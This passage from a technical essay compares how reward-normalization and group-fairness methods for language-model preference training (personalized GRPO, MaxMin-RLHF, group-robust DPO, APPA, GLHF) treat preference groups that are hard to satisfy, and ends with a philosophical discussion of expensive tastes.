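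Wang and colleagues make a seemingly opposite complaint, that GRPO neglects groups with extreme pass rates. Both descriptions are accurate. For a pass rate of ρ, the ordinary gradient is proportional to ρ(1 − ρ), and dividing by the standard deviation leaves √(ρ(1 − ρ)). If the pass rate drops from 50% to 5%, the ordinary gradient shrinks from 0.25 to 0.05, but the weight rises from 2 to 4.6, so the update shrinks only from 0.50 to 0.22. Hard questions thus have more influence than they would without the division, but still less than moderately difficult ones.

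*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) estimates the size of this effect on 215,608 mathematics problems, using the pass rates of an existing model. Problems with pass rates below 10% or above 90% would supply 13.9% of the total update without the division and 24.7% with it. Those figures assume a very large number of answers per problem. In a simulation with eight answers per problem, the division raised the share only from 14.3% to 17.0%, because many sets of answers to these problems were all correct or all incorrect.

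The simulation trained on 6,000 artificial prompts for 150 steps. Among the quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start, the average pass rate reached 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. This suggests that GRPO's division helps hard prompts catch up. However, each prompt had its own parameter, so improving one did not make the others worse.

Ge and colleagues defend dividing by each prompt's deviation as a way to choose step sizes. A prompt whose rewards vary little has a flatter objective, so training can safely take larger steps on it. They prove that this speeds up learning under certain conditions, including that different prompts' gradients are orthogonal. In their experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, dividing by each prompt's deviation worked better than dividing by one shared deviation or not dividing at all. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the three options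 were statistically indistinguishable.

Their argument is about speed and doesn't show that a group deserves more weight because its rewards vary little. The condition on gradients is also unlikely to hold for groups whose preferences require opposite changes to the same parameters.

Personalized GRPO removes the difficulty bias within each group, because it divides rewards for all of the group's prompts by the same standard deviation. The bias between groups remains, but dropping the division would let groups with larger reward scales dominate. Personalized GRPO's strongest advantage is that multiplying all of a group's rewards by 100 has no effect.

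### Where the two methods differ

Small samples weaken GRPO's signal for groups with extreme pass rates. At a pass rate of 10%, 43% of sets of eight answers contain no pass and so produce no update. When a set does contain passes, GRPO tends to underestimate their advantage. The correct advantage at this pass rate is 3, but a single pass in eight gets 2.65, and two passes get 1.73 each. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that this underestimation occurs generally on hard prompts and that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove it.

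Personalized GRPO avoids the problem if the group's prompts are alike, because a long history provides a reliable mean and deviation. The table shows the expected update size, on the same scale as the three-group example, if passing and failing answers differ by the same amount in every group. The GRPO column follows from Bay and Yearick's formula for the update from a set of answers.

| Pass rate | No division | GRPO, eight answers | Personalized GRPO |
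|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.60 |

Under personalized GRPO, the group at 1% gets an update almost four times as large as under GRPO. This is a better argument for personalized GRPO than the original example, though the group at 50% still gets an update five times as large as the group at 1%.

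If prompts within a group vary in pass rate, personalized GRPO can weaken the group's signal instead. Suppose half of a group's prompts have a pass rate of 90% and the other half 10%, so the overall pass rate is 50%. The standard deviation of the reward is then 0.3 for each prompt but 0.5 for the group. With many answers per prompt, GRPO divides the ordinary gradient by 0.3 and personalized GRPO divides it by 0.5, so the expected update is 40% smaller under personalized GRPO.

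However, the group's signal would grow by Wang and colleagues' measure, the average size of the advantages. That average rises from 0.60 to 1.00, because every passing answer has an advantage of 1 and every failing one has −1. Much of the increase comes from an amount added equally to all the answers to a prompt, which doesn't affect the expected update. The average size is therefore a poor measure of how much a group influences the model.

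A reward history that lags behind the model's current performance has a similar effect. If a group had a pass rate of 10% for its first 10,000 answers and 50% for the next 10,000, its historical mean is 0.3. New answers at the 50% rate then have an average advantage of about 0.44 instead of 0. Because this bonus is the same for every answer, it doesn't teach the model which answers are better, though Wang and colleagues describe it as a useful progress signal.

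The equal bonus can affect answer length. Wang and colleagues' training objective, like GRPO's, divides each answer's contribution by its number of words or word pieces. Liu and colleagues, who developed Dr. GRPO, observed that this penalizes long wrong answers less than short ones. The expected update therefore favours longer answers when every answer to a prompt has a negative advantage, and shorter ones when every answer has a positive advantage. A group's hardest prompts could make the model wordier without making it more helpful.

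### Three kinds of hard group

What personalized GRPO does for a group that the model serves badly depends on why its rewards are low.

If all of a user group's rewards are 0, that group has no effect on the model, just as under GRPO.

However, a single reward after a long run of failures has a very large effect. After 1,000 failures, the first success raises the group's mean to about 0.001 and its standard deviation to about 0.03, so that answer gets an advantage of about 32, compared with a maximum of 2.65 under GRPO with eight answers. This helps the model learn from a rare event if the success is real, but the update is just as large if the reward model made a mistake.

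Rewards for formatting, like those in Ramesh and colleagues' puzzles, can also hide the failure. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the correct format earned a tenth as much as a correct answer. If a group's answers are all wrong but 90% of them have the right format, its advantages are the same size as those of a group whose answers are correct 90% of the time.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards most benefits the group for which the model rarely earns a reward. At a pass rate of 1%, that group's ordinary gradient is tiny, and the division multiplies it by 10.

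Unlike GRPO, personalized GRPO produces an update even when all the answers to one of the group's prompts fail. If the group's historical pass rate is 10%, each failing answer gets an advantage of −0.33. The update makes all the sampled answers less likely and shifts probability to answers the model hasn't tried.

This helps when the model can sometimes succeed on the prompt, because the negative updates combine with the large positive ones from successes to point in the right direction on average. If the model can never succeed, the updates cancel out over many samples, but each one still moves the shared parameters. The prompt therefore adds noise, whereas under GRPO it would have no effect.

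**The rewards are low and vary mostly because of noise.** Suppose every answer the model can give one group deserves a reward of about 0.20. The answers' true quality has a standard deviation of only 0.005, while the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.02. The total standard deviation is √(0.005² + 0.02²) ≈ 0.021, so the group's weight is about 48, compared with 5 for a group whose standard deviation is 0.20.

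After the division, both groups' rewards have the same spread, but errors account for 94% of the variance in the first group's advantages. Random errors slow training down but mostly cancel out over time. Systematic errors do more damage. For example, if the reward model slightly overrates long answers, the division turns a trivial preference for length into a strong one.

GRPO also amplifies noise, separately for each prompt. Personalized GRPO is safer when only some of a group's prompts have nearly identical answers. With a group standard deviation of 0.20, rewards of 0.102, 0.104, 0.106 and 0.108 get advantages only 0.01 apart, whereas under GRPO their advantages range from −1.34 to 1.34. Personalized GRPO amplifies noise when the whole group's rewards vary little, as they would for a group whose preferences the model can't satisfy.

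### Recommending films

Wang and colleagues' main experiment used MovieLens-1M, which contains about a million film ratings from 6,040 people. The model received a short description of a user and the films they had watched, and had to pick the next film from four candidates. The researchers grouped users into ten clusters by age, gender and occupation, but people who share these demographic traits may have quite different tastes in films.

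The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The gap is the difference in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served clusters.

| Training | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.7190 | 0.1247 |
| Personalized GRPO, 10 clusters | 0.7566 | 0.1130 |
| Same, half of the cluster labels random | 0.7428 | 0.1200 |
| Same, all cluster labels random | 0.7203 | 0.1840 |
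| Personalized GRPO, 1 cluster | 0.7299 | 0.1010 |
| Personalized GRPO, 20 clusters | 0.7566 | 0.0690 |
| Personalized GRPO, 50 clusters | 0.7409 | 0.2690 |

Accuracy rose by 3.8 percentage points with ten clusters and fell steadily as the researchers randomized more of the labels. This is reasonable evidence that the clusters contain useful information. The gap was much smaller with 20 clusters, a number that a separate statistical test also supported.

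The evidence for greater equality is weaker. The gap was smaller with a single cluster, which treats all users alike, than with ten. Completely random labels should have almost the same effect as a single cluster, since every random cluster has nearly the same mean and deviation, yet the gaps in those two tests were 0.1840 and 0.1010. If both tests measured the gap across the same users, chance alone can change it by about seven times the improvement from GRPO to ten clusters. The number of clusters also matters, because the difference between the best and worst of 50 small clusters is likely to be large even if the model treats them equally.

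The weights can't easily explain a smaller gap either. If accuracy is 66% for the worst-served cluster and 78% for the best-served, their standard deviations are 0.47 and 0.41, so Personalized GRPO gives the best-served cluster about 14% more weight per prompt. The improvement in accuracy may come from treating easy and hard prompts within a cluster equally, or from more reliable averages.

Wang and colleagues also report accuracies of 63.79% for GRPO and 65.77% for personalized GRPO, for the same model choosing from four films. These are 8 to 10 points lower than the figures in the table, so the two sets must come from different runs or test conditions. Personalized GRPO did better in both, by 2.0 points here and 3.8 points in the table.

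The model also learned the task to a useful degree for every cluster, with an average accuracy above 70%, compared with 25% for guessing. The experiment therefore included no group whose preferences the model could hardly ever satisfy.

### Matching reference texts

In three further experiments, the model wrote text and was rewarded mainly for how many words and phrases that text shared with a reference text. One dataset contained music reviews that another language model had written in the style of seven invented characters, such as a 13-year-old pop fan who dislikes metal. The others contained book reviews and descriptions of songs that users had listened to.

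The table shows the word-overlap scores for Qwen3-8B:

| Dataset | GRPO | Personalized GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Invented music reviewers | 0.6075 | 0.6267 |
| Book reviews | 0.6076 | 0.6138 |
| Song descriptions | 0.4340 | 0.4649 |

The gains on this measure are small but consistent. Personalized GRPO did slightly worse on the book reviews and song descriptions when scored by the longest shared sequence of words. The main results show two-word overlap for song descriptions rising from 0.0790 to 0.1067, but the detailed results give the second figure as 0.0856. The 0.1067 is probably a copying error, because it is identical to the standard deviation of the one-word score.

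In direct comparisons, two AI judges preferred the texts from personalized GRPO in 50% to 56% of cases for song descriptions and 67% to 75% for book reviews, depending on the judge and its instructions.

For the book reviews, the "preference groups" were the star ratings from one to five. These are groups of reviews rather than users, since one person can write both five-star and one-star reviews. The experiment suggests that separate reward scales can help a model write in several different styles. It does not establish whether they help the model satisfy different people, because text can resemble a reference without being what a user wants, and a good answer can share few words with the reference.

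### Normalizing several rewards for one answer

Personalized GRPO assumes that each answer serves one user from one group. Developers may also want to score the same answer on several criteria, such as correctness, length and format. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, examines what happens when GRPO adds such rewards together.

Suppose the model samples two answers, and each can earn one point for each of two goals. If the first answer earns 0 points and the second earns 1, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second earns 2 points by meeting both goals, the advantages are the same. The NVIDIA researchers therefore normalize each reward separately, add the results, and rescale the sums across the whole batch. Before rescaling, an answer that meets both goals has an advantage of 1.41, twice that of an answer that meets only one.

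Dropping the division, as Dr. GRPO does, also distinguishes these two cases, with advantages of 0.5 and 1 for the better answer. But it did less well when the researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to use software tools, with rewards for correct calls and for the right format. Over five runs, separate normalization scored higher than GRPO on both. Training without the division improved correctness about as much, but the model failed to learn the format.

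A developer could treat each preference group's rating of an answer as one of these rewards. Normalizing each group's ratings separately would prevent a group with a large reward scale from dominating the others. A group that rated all the answers to a prompt equally badly would contribute nothing for that prompt. But if its ratings differed slightly because of noise, those differences would count as much as another group's strong preferences.

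According to the NVIDIA team, setting weights doesn't fully control the outcome. When one goal is much easier than another, the model may concentrate on the easy one even if the developer gives the hard one more weight. Their solution is to give the easy reward only to answers that also reach a set score on the hard goal. This works when the hard goal is achievable. If the hard goal were to satisfy a group that no answer can satisfy, no answer would earn the easy reward, and the model would stop learning from the other group's reward as well.

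Separate normalization also can't resolve a direct conflict. Suppose one group likes the first two of three answers and another likes only the third, so their rewards are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The rewards add up to (1, 1, 1), so GRPO produces no update. The NVIDIA paper presents this as a case in which separate normalization preserves a difference. The first group's normalized rewards are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15, and the second group's are −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15. The two groups' signals are now equally large, but with equal weights they add up to zero for every answer.

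## One set of answers for groups that disagree

A conditioned policy can answer each group differently, but a model without information about a user's group has to give everyone the same answers. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses an example to show what can go wrong when a developer pools users' feedback. A model can give one of three answers. Half of the users rank them A, B, C from best to worst, and the other half rank them C, B, A.

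| Answer | Reward, first half | Reward, second half | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | ½ | ½ | 1 | ¼ | ½ |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Every pair of answers splits the users evenly in the pooled comparisons, so a single reward model gives all three answers the same score. The policy may then choose A or C by chance, which leaves half of the users with a reward of 0. If the developer records who made each comparison and learns a separate reward for each group, the Nash and maximin objectives both select B, the compromise. The utilitarian sum is 1 for every answer, so it does not favor B.

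If the policy can vary its answers, the compromise B is no longer the only best option under the Nash and maximin aims. Giving A half of the time and C the other half also gives each group an average reward of ½. If B were worth 0.6 to everyone, it would be best under every aim. Pooled comparisons would still split evenly if people always chose the answer they preferred, because those choices show which answer each person prefers but not by how much.

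### Maximizing the lowest reward

Pooling does more harm when one group is larger. Suppose 80% of users always choose answer X over answer Y, and 20% always choose Y. The pooled reward model learns that X wins 80% of the time and scores it 1.39 points above Y. Reinforcement learning then pushes the policy towards X for everyone.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, present an impossibility result about this. They define a group's alignment gap as the reward it would get from a policy trained for it alone, minus the reward it gets from the policy trained on pooled feedback. Both rewards include the penalty for drifting from the starting model. They prove that the gap is at least

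constant × ε × (1 − η)

where η is the group's share of the population and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. With two groups, ε is simply the difference between their choice probabilities. Small groups with unusual preferences therefore have the largest guaranteed gap. The result applies to training on a single pooled reward. Separate reward models remove that source of error, but they can't close the gap completely if the groups want opposite answers from the same policy.

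MaxMin-RLHF, the method that Chakraborty and colleagues propose, has four steps:

1. Choose a number of groups, start with one reward model for each, and assign every user to the model that best predicts their choices.
2. Retrain each reward model on its assigned users, and repeat both steps until the models settle.
3. Measure the policy's average reward under each reward model and find the lowest.
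4. Update the policy to raise that group's reward, then return to step 3.

The alignment gap measures each group against its own achievable optimum, but step 3 compares raw rewards. The training therefore doesn't target the quantity in the theorem.

A first experiment used GPT-2, a small language model, to write film reviews. In the training data, 80% of the comparisons came from a simulated group that preferred positive reviews and 20% from one that preferred short reviews. Training on a single reward produced positive but wordy reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short, positive ones. However, the first group was indifferent to length and the second to sentiment, so a short, positive review could satisfy both. The experiment shows that MaxMin-RLHF can recover a neglected preference, but it didn't test how the method handles conflicting preferences.

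The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 simulated the users. With equal numbers of users from two groups, a pooled reward model predicted 66.8% of one group's choices and 70.4% of the other's. When one group outnumbered the other 10 to 1, the reward model predicted 71.6% of the majority's choices and only 42.0% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing.

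The next table shows the percentage of the time GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, for three pairs of groups. The second number in each cell is for the group that was the minority in the 10 to 1 data.

| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward, 10 to 1 | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |
| Pooled reward, 1 to 1 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
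| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |

In the first pair, the minority's win rate rose from 45.1% to 60.0%, a relative gain of 33%, and the majority's rose slightly too. But MaxMin-RLHF seems to have trained its reward models on equal numbers of users from each group. If so, it is fairer to compare it with the pooled model trained on equal numbers, and the second group's gain is then only 2 to 8 percentage points. The test used only 50 prompts. With one comparison per prompt, each win rate would have a standard error of about 7 points, so chance could explain the smaller gains.

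### Reward models with no common zero or unit

Step 3 of MaxMin-RLHF makes sense only if a reward of 1 means the same for every group. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't ensure this, because it uses only differences between rewards. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the predicted choices.

The constant added to a group's scores can decide which group's preferred answer the policy gives. Suppose group P's reward model gives a short answer 2 points and a long answer 0, while group Q's gives them 0 and 2. The maximin policy gives each answer half of the time, and both groups average 1 point. Now add 3 to both of Q's scores. Q's model still predicts the same choices, but its lower score is now 3, which is above P's higher score of 2. P's average is therefore always the lower of the two, so the maximin policy always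 gives the short answer.

More data wouldn't solve this. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that the fitted rewards of two items can be meaningfully compared only if similar training comparisons connect them. If people compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data give no basis for comparing a poem's reward with a program's. The same reasoning applies to separate groups of users, since nobody in P compares P's satisfaction with Q's.

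A developer could set a common zero by subtracting the reward that each group gets from the starting model. The group with the lowest value would then be the one that has gained least from training, but the starting model might already have served that group well. Subtracting each group's running average, as personalized GRPO does, would show which group has improved least relative to its own past rewards, and that isn't necessarily the worst-off group either.

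The unit is harder to fix. In a Bradley–Terry model, a large difference in reward means that people choose consistently, not that they care a lot. If a group chooses the better of two answers 95% of the time, the fitted difference is 2.94 points. If erratic choices reduce the figure to 60%, the difference is only 0.41, even if the answer matters just as much to that group. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) describes one way this can happen. A difference between two answers may be important but hard to notice, so people choose almost at random and the model scores the answers about equally. The paper shows that comparisons alone cannot separate reward from attention.

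*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) likewise argues that how often people choose one answer over another can badly misrepresent how much an improvement matters. It adds that real datasets usually contain only one comparison between any two answers, so a developer can't measure those frequencies directly. In its experiments, the Bradley–Terry model predicted people's numerical ratings poorly.

Another option is to score each group's worst available answer 0 and its best 1. This makes the scores easy to compare, but it assumes that every group has the same amount at stake. A group that mildly prefers one greeting to another would count as much as a group that needs accurate medical information.

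### A group with a low ceiling

Even with comparable rewards, MaxMin-RLHF can let one group hold back another without gaining anything itself. Suppose every answer the model can give is worth 0.3 to group P, while group Q's reward starts at 0.2 and could reach 0.9. The method trains for Q, the group with the lower reward, until Q passes 0.3. It then trains for P, but all answers are equally good for P, so the only consistent pressure on the policy is the penalty for drifting from the starting model. That penalty pulls the policy back, lowering Q's reward until Q has the minimum again.

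Q's reward therefore stays at about 0.3, although raising it to 0.9 would not lower P's. The minimum is 0.3 either way, and the penalty is smaller if the policy changes less. Leximin would raise Q's reward, because it compares the second-lowest reward when the lowest is tied. Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments don't test for this problem, because both groups' preferences left room for improvement.

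### Comparing losses instead of rewards

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies Group DRO to the DPO loss, without separate reward models. This gives priority to the group whose choices the policy predicts worst. The method also corrects for group size, so that a small group doesn't lose influence just because it supplies fewer comparisons.

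The prompt names the user's group, so this is a conditioned policy, but a developer could train a common policy with the same objective by leaving the group out. The objective also solves part of the comparability problem, because any constant added to a group's rewards cancels out of the DPO loss, every group starts at a loss of about 0.69, and the unit is the same for all groups. However, the loss measures how well the policy predicts people's choices, not how satisfied they are.

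As in other uses of Group DRO, a group with erratic feedback can always have the highest loss. If members agree with the group's majority choice in each pair only 60% of the time, the group's loss can fall only from 0.69 to 0.67, yet the method would keep raising the group's weight.

Direct conflict between groups can stop a shared policy from learning at all. If two groups always make opposite choices between two answers, favouring either answer more than the starting model does raises one group's loss above its starting value of 0.69. The starting model therefore has the lowest worst-group loss on that pair, even if it already prefers one of the answers.

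The main test used Gemma-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, and survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with between 309 and 712 questions per country. It compared the group-robust method with ordinary training on identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO with a squared loss. Over five runs, the group-robust version had a lower worst-country loss, predicted the worst country's preferences more accurately and reduced the difference between the best and worst countries. It gave more weight to the two countries that the model had predicted worst at the start.

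This test had little of the noise that disrupts worst-group training. The survey records what share of each country's respondents chose each option, but the researchers always treated the most popular option as the winner and a random other option as the loser. An option that 40% chose could count as much as one that 90% chose. This removed the disagreement within each country, so all five countries could in principle reach a low loss.

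Smaller experiments with artificial data also measured each group's regret, which is how far its reward falls short of the best possible for that group. The group-robust method reduced the largest regret as well as the largest loss. Giving more weight to each comparison from the smaller group worked nearly as well when the groups differed only in size, but weighting by size had no effect when they were equally large and differed in difficulty. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers little advantage when groups are similar in both size and difficulty, and that focusing on the worst case can lower average performance.

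### Small minorities and badly estimated rewards

Maximin training needs an accurate reward model for the worst-off group, and a small group supplies little data for one. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film review experiment with different group sizes. As the minority's share of the data fell, MaxMin-RLHF served it worse, because the method still gave the minority priority but trained on a poor estimate of what it wanted. The minority's results came close to the majority's only when its share reached about 20%.

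SharedRep-RLHF uses comparisons from all groups to train one layer of the reward network, which scores each answer on a few shared traits. Each group's reward is a weighted average of those scores, so a minority's few comparisons only have to determine its weights. In the theoretical analysis, the bound on the estimation error shrinks with the square root of the total number of comparisons instead of the group's own number. The method subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the estimated rewards and then, like MaxMin-RLHF, maximizes the lowest group's reward.

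Mukherjee and colleagues tested this on three tasks: film reviews, mathematics problems and dialogues with a single reply. For film reviews, the majority wanted short text, and the minority's score gave 70% of the weight to positive sentiment and 30% to brevity. For school mathematics problems, both groups gave 20% of the weight to a correct answer. The majority gave the other 80% to brevity, while the minority gave it to detailed, step-by-step explanations. The table shows the minority's average score on these two tasks:

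| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A maximin policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.808 for reviews and 0.415 for mathematics. Sharing helped at every group size for reviews, where the groups had a substantial preference in common. In mathematics, it helped only up to a 10% minority share and lowered the minority's score above that. Win rates against the policy trained on the true rewards followed the same pattern. At a 5% share, SharedRep-RLHF won 25.3% of comparisons and MaxMin-RLHF won 4.9%, but at 20%, SharedRep-RLHF won 22.8% and MaxMin-RLHF won 31.7%. Mukherjee and colleagues nevertheless write that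 their method "dominates" on this measure.

A similar reversal occurred when French shared a model with English. Sharing helped French when it had little data and harmed it when it had plenty. If two groups want opposite styles, the majority's comparisons may make the shared traits fit the minority poorly, and a minority with enough data is better off with its own reward model. The MaxMin-RLHF scores for mathematics are erratic, since the minority did better with 1% of the data than with 5% or 10%. Repeated training runs might therefore change where one method overtakes the other.

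Even with shared traits, the groups' rewards have no common zero point. Adding a constant to one trait's score raises each group's reward in proportion to that group's weight on the trait, but changes none of the predicted choices. Which group has the lowest reward can therefore depend on an arbitrary constant.

Mukherjee and colleagues also state that the worst-off group is the one whose ideal policy spreads its probability most widely over possible answers. This can be true only if something fixes the zero point of each group's reward scale, since adding a constant to a group's rewards can change which group has the lowest reward but never changes any group's ideal policy. Where it is true, it suggests that maximin training favours groups whose fitted rewards barely differ between answers. Such a group may be almost indifferent, or its feedback may be too erratic for the reward model to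 learn clear preferences. Either way, it has less to gain from a change in the policy than a group with strong, consistent preferences.

Collecting more feedback from a small group can also improve its reward model. Ding and colleagues' method directs human labelling towards people whom the current labels represent badly. At one of the settings they tested, the same reduction in labelling error counts about 2.5 times as much for a person whose labels score 0.7 for accuracy as for one whose labels score 0.9. Low ceilings aren't a problem here, because anyone's accuracy score reaches 1 if humans label all of that person's comparisons. The method therefore stops prioritising a person once their labels are good, whether or not the model can satisfy them.

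### Between the average and the minimum

*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) argues that averaging rewards neglects the worst-off groups, while taking the minimum ignores useful feedback from everyone else. Its method gives every group some weight. The method suits groups that can't share their data, because a central server sends out the model's answers and each group returns only its rewards.

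APPA keeps a running average h of each group's rewards and sets the group's weight in proportion to

exp((1 − h)/0.1)

The method multiplies each group's reward by its weight, takes the exponential, averages the results across groups and takes the logarithm of that average. If the rewards are nearly equal, with a standard deviation below about 10% of their mean, it uses a plain average instead.

Suppose two groups have average rewards of 0.6 and 0.8. A small increase in the first group's reward then counts about 11 times as much as the same increase in the second's. If the first group stays at 0.6 while the second rises to 0.9, the ratio grows to about 34. The second group always keeps some influence, whereas under MaxMin-RLHF it can lose all of it. But a group whose reward can't rise much still gets most of the weight for as long as the gap lasts.

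The experiments used survey questions, with countries as the groups in one dataset and US demographic groups in the other. In one task, a single model had to rank the answer options, and each group's reward measured how closely the ranking matched its own. The table shows the average score across groups, followed by the worst group's score:

| Survey and model | Averaging | Minimum | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|
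| Countries, Gemma-2-2B | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| Countries, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| Countries, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
| US groups, Gemma-2-2B | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
| US groups, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
| US groups, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

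Srewa and colleagues report that APPA improved the worst group's score by up to 28% over averaging. That figure comes from the first row, where the worst group scored 0.359 with averaging and 0.461 with APPA. But the worst group had scored 0.434 before any training, so much of the 28% comes from averaging having lowered the score. APPA improved on the original model by only 6%.

The drawback of taking the minimum is less clear than the argument for APPA implies. Compared with averaging, taking the minimum raised the worst group's score in all six rows, while the average score fell in three and rose in the other three. In a second task, where the model predicted what share of a group would choose each option, training on the minimum did not reliably raise the worst group's score. With Llama-3.2-3B on the US survey, for instance, the worst group scored 0.811 under the minimum rule and 0.824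 under averaging.

APPA also earned a higher average reward than the averaging method in five of the six rows. Averaging trains directly for that measure, so it should be hard to beat if training succeeds and runs long enough. Its lower scores suggest the training runs stopped short of the best policy or the results vary a lot between runs. The paper gives no error bars, and APPA's advantage may come partly from easier training rather than a better balance between groups.

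Comparing rewards across groups is less of a problem for APPA than for MaxMin-RLHF, because every group's reward measures similarity on the same scale from 0 to 1. But a model can match a group's survey answers without benefiting its members. Another model predicts the group preferences used in both training and the final test, so errors in those predictions would not show up in the scores.

### Each group's own best result as a yardstick

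Measuring each group against its own achievable optimum would address the low-ceiling problem, but this still seems rare in preference training. AutoMixAlign compares a shared model with specialist models, but for tasks rather than user groups. The clearest recent example for user groups is *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026). It points out that Group Robust Preference Optimization limits the largest loss but not each group's excess loss, so a group whose loss is below the maximum can remain far from its own best result.

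Their measure, called distortion, is

best welfare the group could get from one fixed mixture of answers / welfare it gets from the policy

A value of 1 means the policy does as well as the best fixed mixture for that group. A group whose best achievable score is low can reach 1 as easily as any other group, so its low scores don't justify giving it extra training indefinitely.

The GLHF algorithm keeps a mixture of answers for each group and learns from one comparison per user. A user who belongs to several groups gets a weighted combination of their mixtures. After each comparison, the algorithm shifts the mixtures of that user's groups towards the winning answer and gives more weight to groups whose mixture would have done better than the combined one. The final policy averages the policies from all rounds.

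The guarantee assumes that everyone's welfare lies between 0 and 1 and that everyone's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model with the same consistency, β. With enough data, each group's distortion is at most

(β/2) × (e^β + 1)/(e^β − 1)

This limit is 1.08 for β = 1 and 2.07 for β = 4. It gets worse as people choose more consistently, because perfectly consistent choices show only which answer is better, not by how much. The two assumptions supply the common zero and unit that fitted reward models lack. If one group chooses more erratically than another, the assumption of equal consistency fails. Moving the zero also changes the measure. For example, the ratio of 0.8 to 0.4 is 2, but adding 1 to both numbers reduces it to 1.29.

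Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people in six overlapping groups. The worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08 under GLHF and 1.28 under a standard method that learns one mixture for everyone. Serving the coffees at random gave 1.12, so the standard method, which trains on the whole population's preferences, was worse for that group than no training. In a second test, with simulated ratings of six answers to a science question, the figures were 1.07 for GLHF, 1.36 for the standard method and 1.74 for random answers.

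GLHF gets these results by giving different groups different answers, so it doesn't resolve conflicts under a common policy. In Zhong and colleagues' example, each half of the users could get a reward of 1 from its favourite answer. Under any common policy, the two halves' average rewards add up to 1, so at least one half gets ½ or less and has a distortion of at least 2. Answer B gives both halves a distortion of exactly 2.

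Brodkey and colleagues also describe two recent ways to choose a common policy without maximizing the minimum. Kim and colleagues (2026) represent groups in proportion to their size, which would give A and C half of the time each in this example. Latham and Moharrami (2026) maximize the whole population's welfare while guaranteeing protected groups a minimum level. A group that has reached the guaranteed level can't keep claiming more weight. But if the developer sets the level higher than the group can achieve, no policy can satisfy the constraint.

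## Expensive tastes: what utilitarian and leximin aims would ask of training

Since the 1970s, philosophers and economists have argued about what society owes to people who need far more than others to be equally content. The best-known example is Louis, who needs ancient claret and plovers' eggs to reach an ordinary level of welfare. Dworkin (1981), in *What Is Equality*, asks whether a society that treats people as equals would have to give more money to people with such tastes. A similar question arises when one preference group needs much more data, weight or model capacity than the others to be equally satisfied.

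### Who should pay for an expensive taste

Dworkin compares two meanings of equality. Equality of welfare requires society to distribute money and goods so that people are equally happy, or equally successful in getting what they want. Equality of resources requires society to give people equal shares of money and goods. In his example, a wealthy man writing his will has to choose between the two. One of his children is blind, another is a playboy with expensive tastes, and a third is a poet with humble needs. Equality of welfare seems right for the blind child, who needs more money than the others to live equally well. But it would also give the playboy more than the poet, which most people would think unfair.

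Dworkin's solution is to count physical and mental powers as resources. A blind person then has fewer resources than other people and so has a claim to compensation, while Louis has no claim.

Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, agrees about Louis, but only because Louis deliberately cultivated his taste. Cohen contrasts him with Paul, who loves photography but can't afford it, and who can't help hating fishing, a cheap hobby that Fred loves. Under equality of resources, Paul has no complaint, because he could afford to fish as easily as Fred does. Cohen would subsidize Paul's photography because Paul didn't choose his expensive taste. Richard Arneson's principle of equal opportunity for welfare, which Cohen also discusses, leads to the same conclusions about Louis and Paul, because it allows inequality that results from people's own choices but not from bad luck. Cohen's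 own principle covers resources as well as welfare, so he would give a wheelchair to a man who can't walk even if that man is unusually cheerful.

Dworkin makes an exception for cravings, which he treats as handicaps if people wish they didn't have them. Cohen replies that someone who loves rarely performed music may be glad to love it and regret only that it is expensive.

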